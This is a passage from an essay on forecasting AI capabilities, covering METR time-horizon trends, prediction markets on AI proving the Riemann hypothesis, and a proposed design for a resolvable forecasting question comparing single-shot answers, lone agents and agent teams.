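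Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, after METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the project shortened its timelines again in November, following METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

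The model's forecast is very sensitive to whether the trend accelerates. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo also didn't know what horizon an automated coder needs, and wondered whether a month at 80 percent reliability was enough or whether the horizon had to be 100 years. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers, if good measurements existed.

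### Expert surveys and prediction markets

Academics have given later dates, though for broader milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047. With a different definition of the milestone, the median was 2116. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. These dates don't contradict a forecast of automated coding in 2028, since a system could replace programmers long before it could outdo the best lawyers and teachers. They also don't show whether the system that reaches the broader milestone will be one model answering once or a thousand agents.

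Questions about famous mathematical problems have definite answers, and the Riemann hypothesis was a hard test for forecasters. In November 2025, the median forecast for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2059, based on 21 forecasters. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the median was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before Alpöge announced the proof. He adds that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so 2035 is probably later than they really expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Claude itself gave a 0.05 percent probability of a proof within a 40-day window.

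A few people made better forecasts. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. After the announcement, the chance on real-money markets that somebody would resolve P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, though he thinks 5 percent was too low.

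The forecasters were mostly wrong about what mathematicians could do with a new model within a year. They weren't comparing workflows, so their mistake is no evidence that the long running time or the use of a team explains the result.

The rules of these questions also matter a great deal, as three examples show:

| Question | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI settles a Millennium Prize problem | The system operates "independently", and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median August 2035, 18 forecasters |
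| Manifold: who proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028? | Separate answers for people, AI and a collaboration; needs peer review and a prestigious journal | No proof 75%, collaboration 20%, AI 3%, people 1.7% |
| Manifold: AI solves one of 129 conjectures | The conjecture was on a Wikipedia list on 1 August 2025, and most mathematicians accept the proof | 29% before 2027, 50% before 2029 |

The wording of the first question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), excludes a proof on which Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. It is less clear whether the wording also excludes a case like Sumner's, where a person with no expertise typed "Push it to 2/3". The journal requirement adds a delay that has little to do with AI, since Lean's maintainers checked the Riemann proof in about a day.

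Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* comes closest to the source test because it separates a joint proof from one by AI alone. In February 2026 its traders gave about a 25 percent chance of some proof by the deadline, far more than Metaculus's date implied, but there were only 16 of them. Prices on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* implied a 68 percent chance before 2032 but 66 percent before 2033, which is inconsistent because any proof that meets the first deadline also meets the second. None of the three questions covers whether the same model could have found the proof in a single answer.

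### Do trend forecasts overshoot real work?

Naam argues that trend forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. For estimates based on the capability index, he finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google. He puts the error in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 100-fold. He reads the scenario as predicting that agents would by now complete tasks lasting several months, and even one working month is more than 600 times as long as the 16 minutes he calculated for OpenAI.

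A gap of that size could still close quickly, since, as Naam notes, a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that performance on real work is improving too slowly for this to happen soon, but that depends heavily on the success rate used. By rough estimates from OpenAI's March and October figures, the 80 percent horizon rose from about 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At that pace, it would take nearly ten years to grow 33-fold. The 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, and at that pace it would reach METR's working week in less than two years. Each projection uses only two data points, so neither is a good forecast, but they show why people can disagree about the same company data.

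Part of the mismatch comes from how task length is measured. *AI 2027* used METR's definition and, as Naam acknowledges, said that real work might differ from it. Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter, had similarly noted that although most emails take less than an hour to write, AI systems with a one-hour horizon on software tasks had not automated email.

There is also evidence of the opposite error. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times longer than on METR's set, and possibly more than 100 times. Its author had expected a factor of about four. Cotra, too, thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on very precisely specified projects such as a C compiler.

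The trend predicts a horizon about 18 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks, at 50 percent success, and about 20 times too short for easily checked software. If both ratios held for the same model, its horizon would vary about 360-fold with the kind of task. Naam's figures suggest that a forecast about long runs should specify how well agents can check the work, but they don't show that long runs add little everywhere.

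The company evidence has also moved forecasters in opposite directions. Naam points to economists who attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Mowshowitz, responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic, puts the chance that a system will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

### How to write a question that could be resolved

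A forecasting question about novelty in kind has to define a "feasible" number of attempts and give both ways of working the same model. One version might have these rules:

1. **Model.** The organisers name one version of one model and keep it for the whole test, at its highest reasoning effort. A single-shot request may not launch subagents.
2. **Tasks.** There are five tasks, each with an automatic checker. A correct answer fits into 50,000 tokens, so that a workflow can't win just by writing more than one response allows.
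3. **Baseline.** The model gives 10,000 separate single answers to each task, and the checker tests them all.
4. **Budget.** Whatever the baseline costs on a task, one long-running agent gets the same amount, and so does a team.
5. **Feedback.** The agent and the team have the same tools and may run the checker while they work. Nobody sends them messages after the start.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task descriptions are public, so a company could buy or generate training data on the same topics. METR warns that its expenditure horizon will be too short if the model's developer has trained on the problem, or if other agents have already found some of the improvements. The organisers should therefore write new tasks and keep them secret. If they publish a digital fingerprint of the files on the first day, they can later prove that nobody swapped a task.

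Forecasters could then assign probabilities to four outcomes:

| Result | Answer |
|---|---|
| Single answers solve at least one task | No gain in kind on this set |
| Single answers solve none; the lone agent solves three or more | New in kind, without a team |
| Single answers solve none; only the team solves three or more | New in kind, and only the team achieved it at this budget |
| None of these | The tasks were too hard |

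Testing on five tasks is much better than testing on one. If the model's success rate on a task is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that a baseline of 10,000 single answers will all fail, and the workflow would then get credit for something that single answers can do. The chance that the baseline misses all five such tasks is below 1 percent. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, however, it would miss all five about 61 percent of the time. The question therefore needs an explicit rule that anything beyond 10,000 attempts counts as infeasible.

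If a single answer costs a dollar, each of the three ways of working costs $50,000, for a total of $150,000. That is expensive for a forecasting question, but the cost per task is $10,000, the same amount METR allowed for each run on the NanoGPT speedrun.

In this design, the agents still have an advantage over the baseline because they can run the checker as they work and correct their mistakes. A fourth group, in which a lone agent works without the checker, would show how much of the gain comes from that feedback. The organisers could also repeat the test with the next model to see whether it can solve in one answer the tasks that once needed a team, but they would have to keep the tasks secret after the first round.
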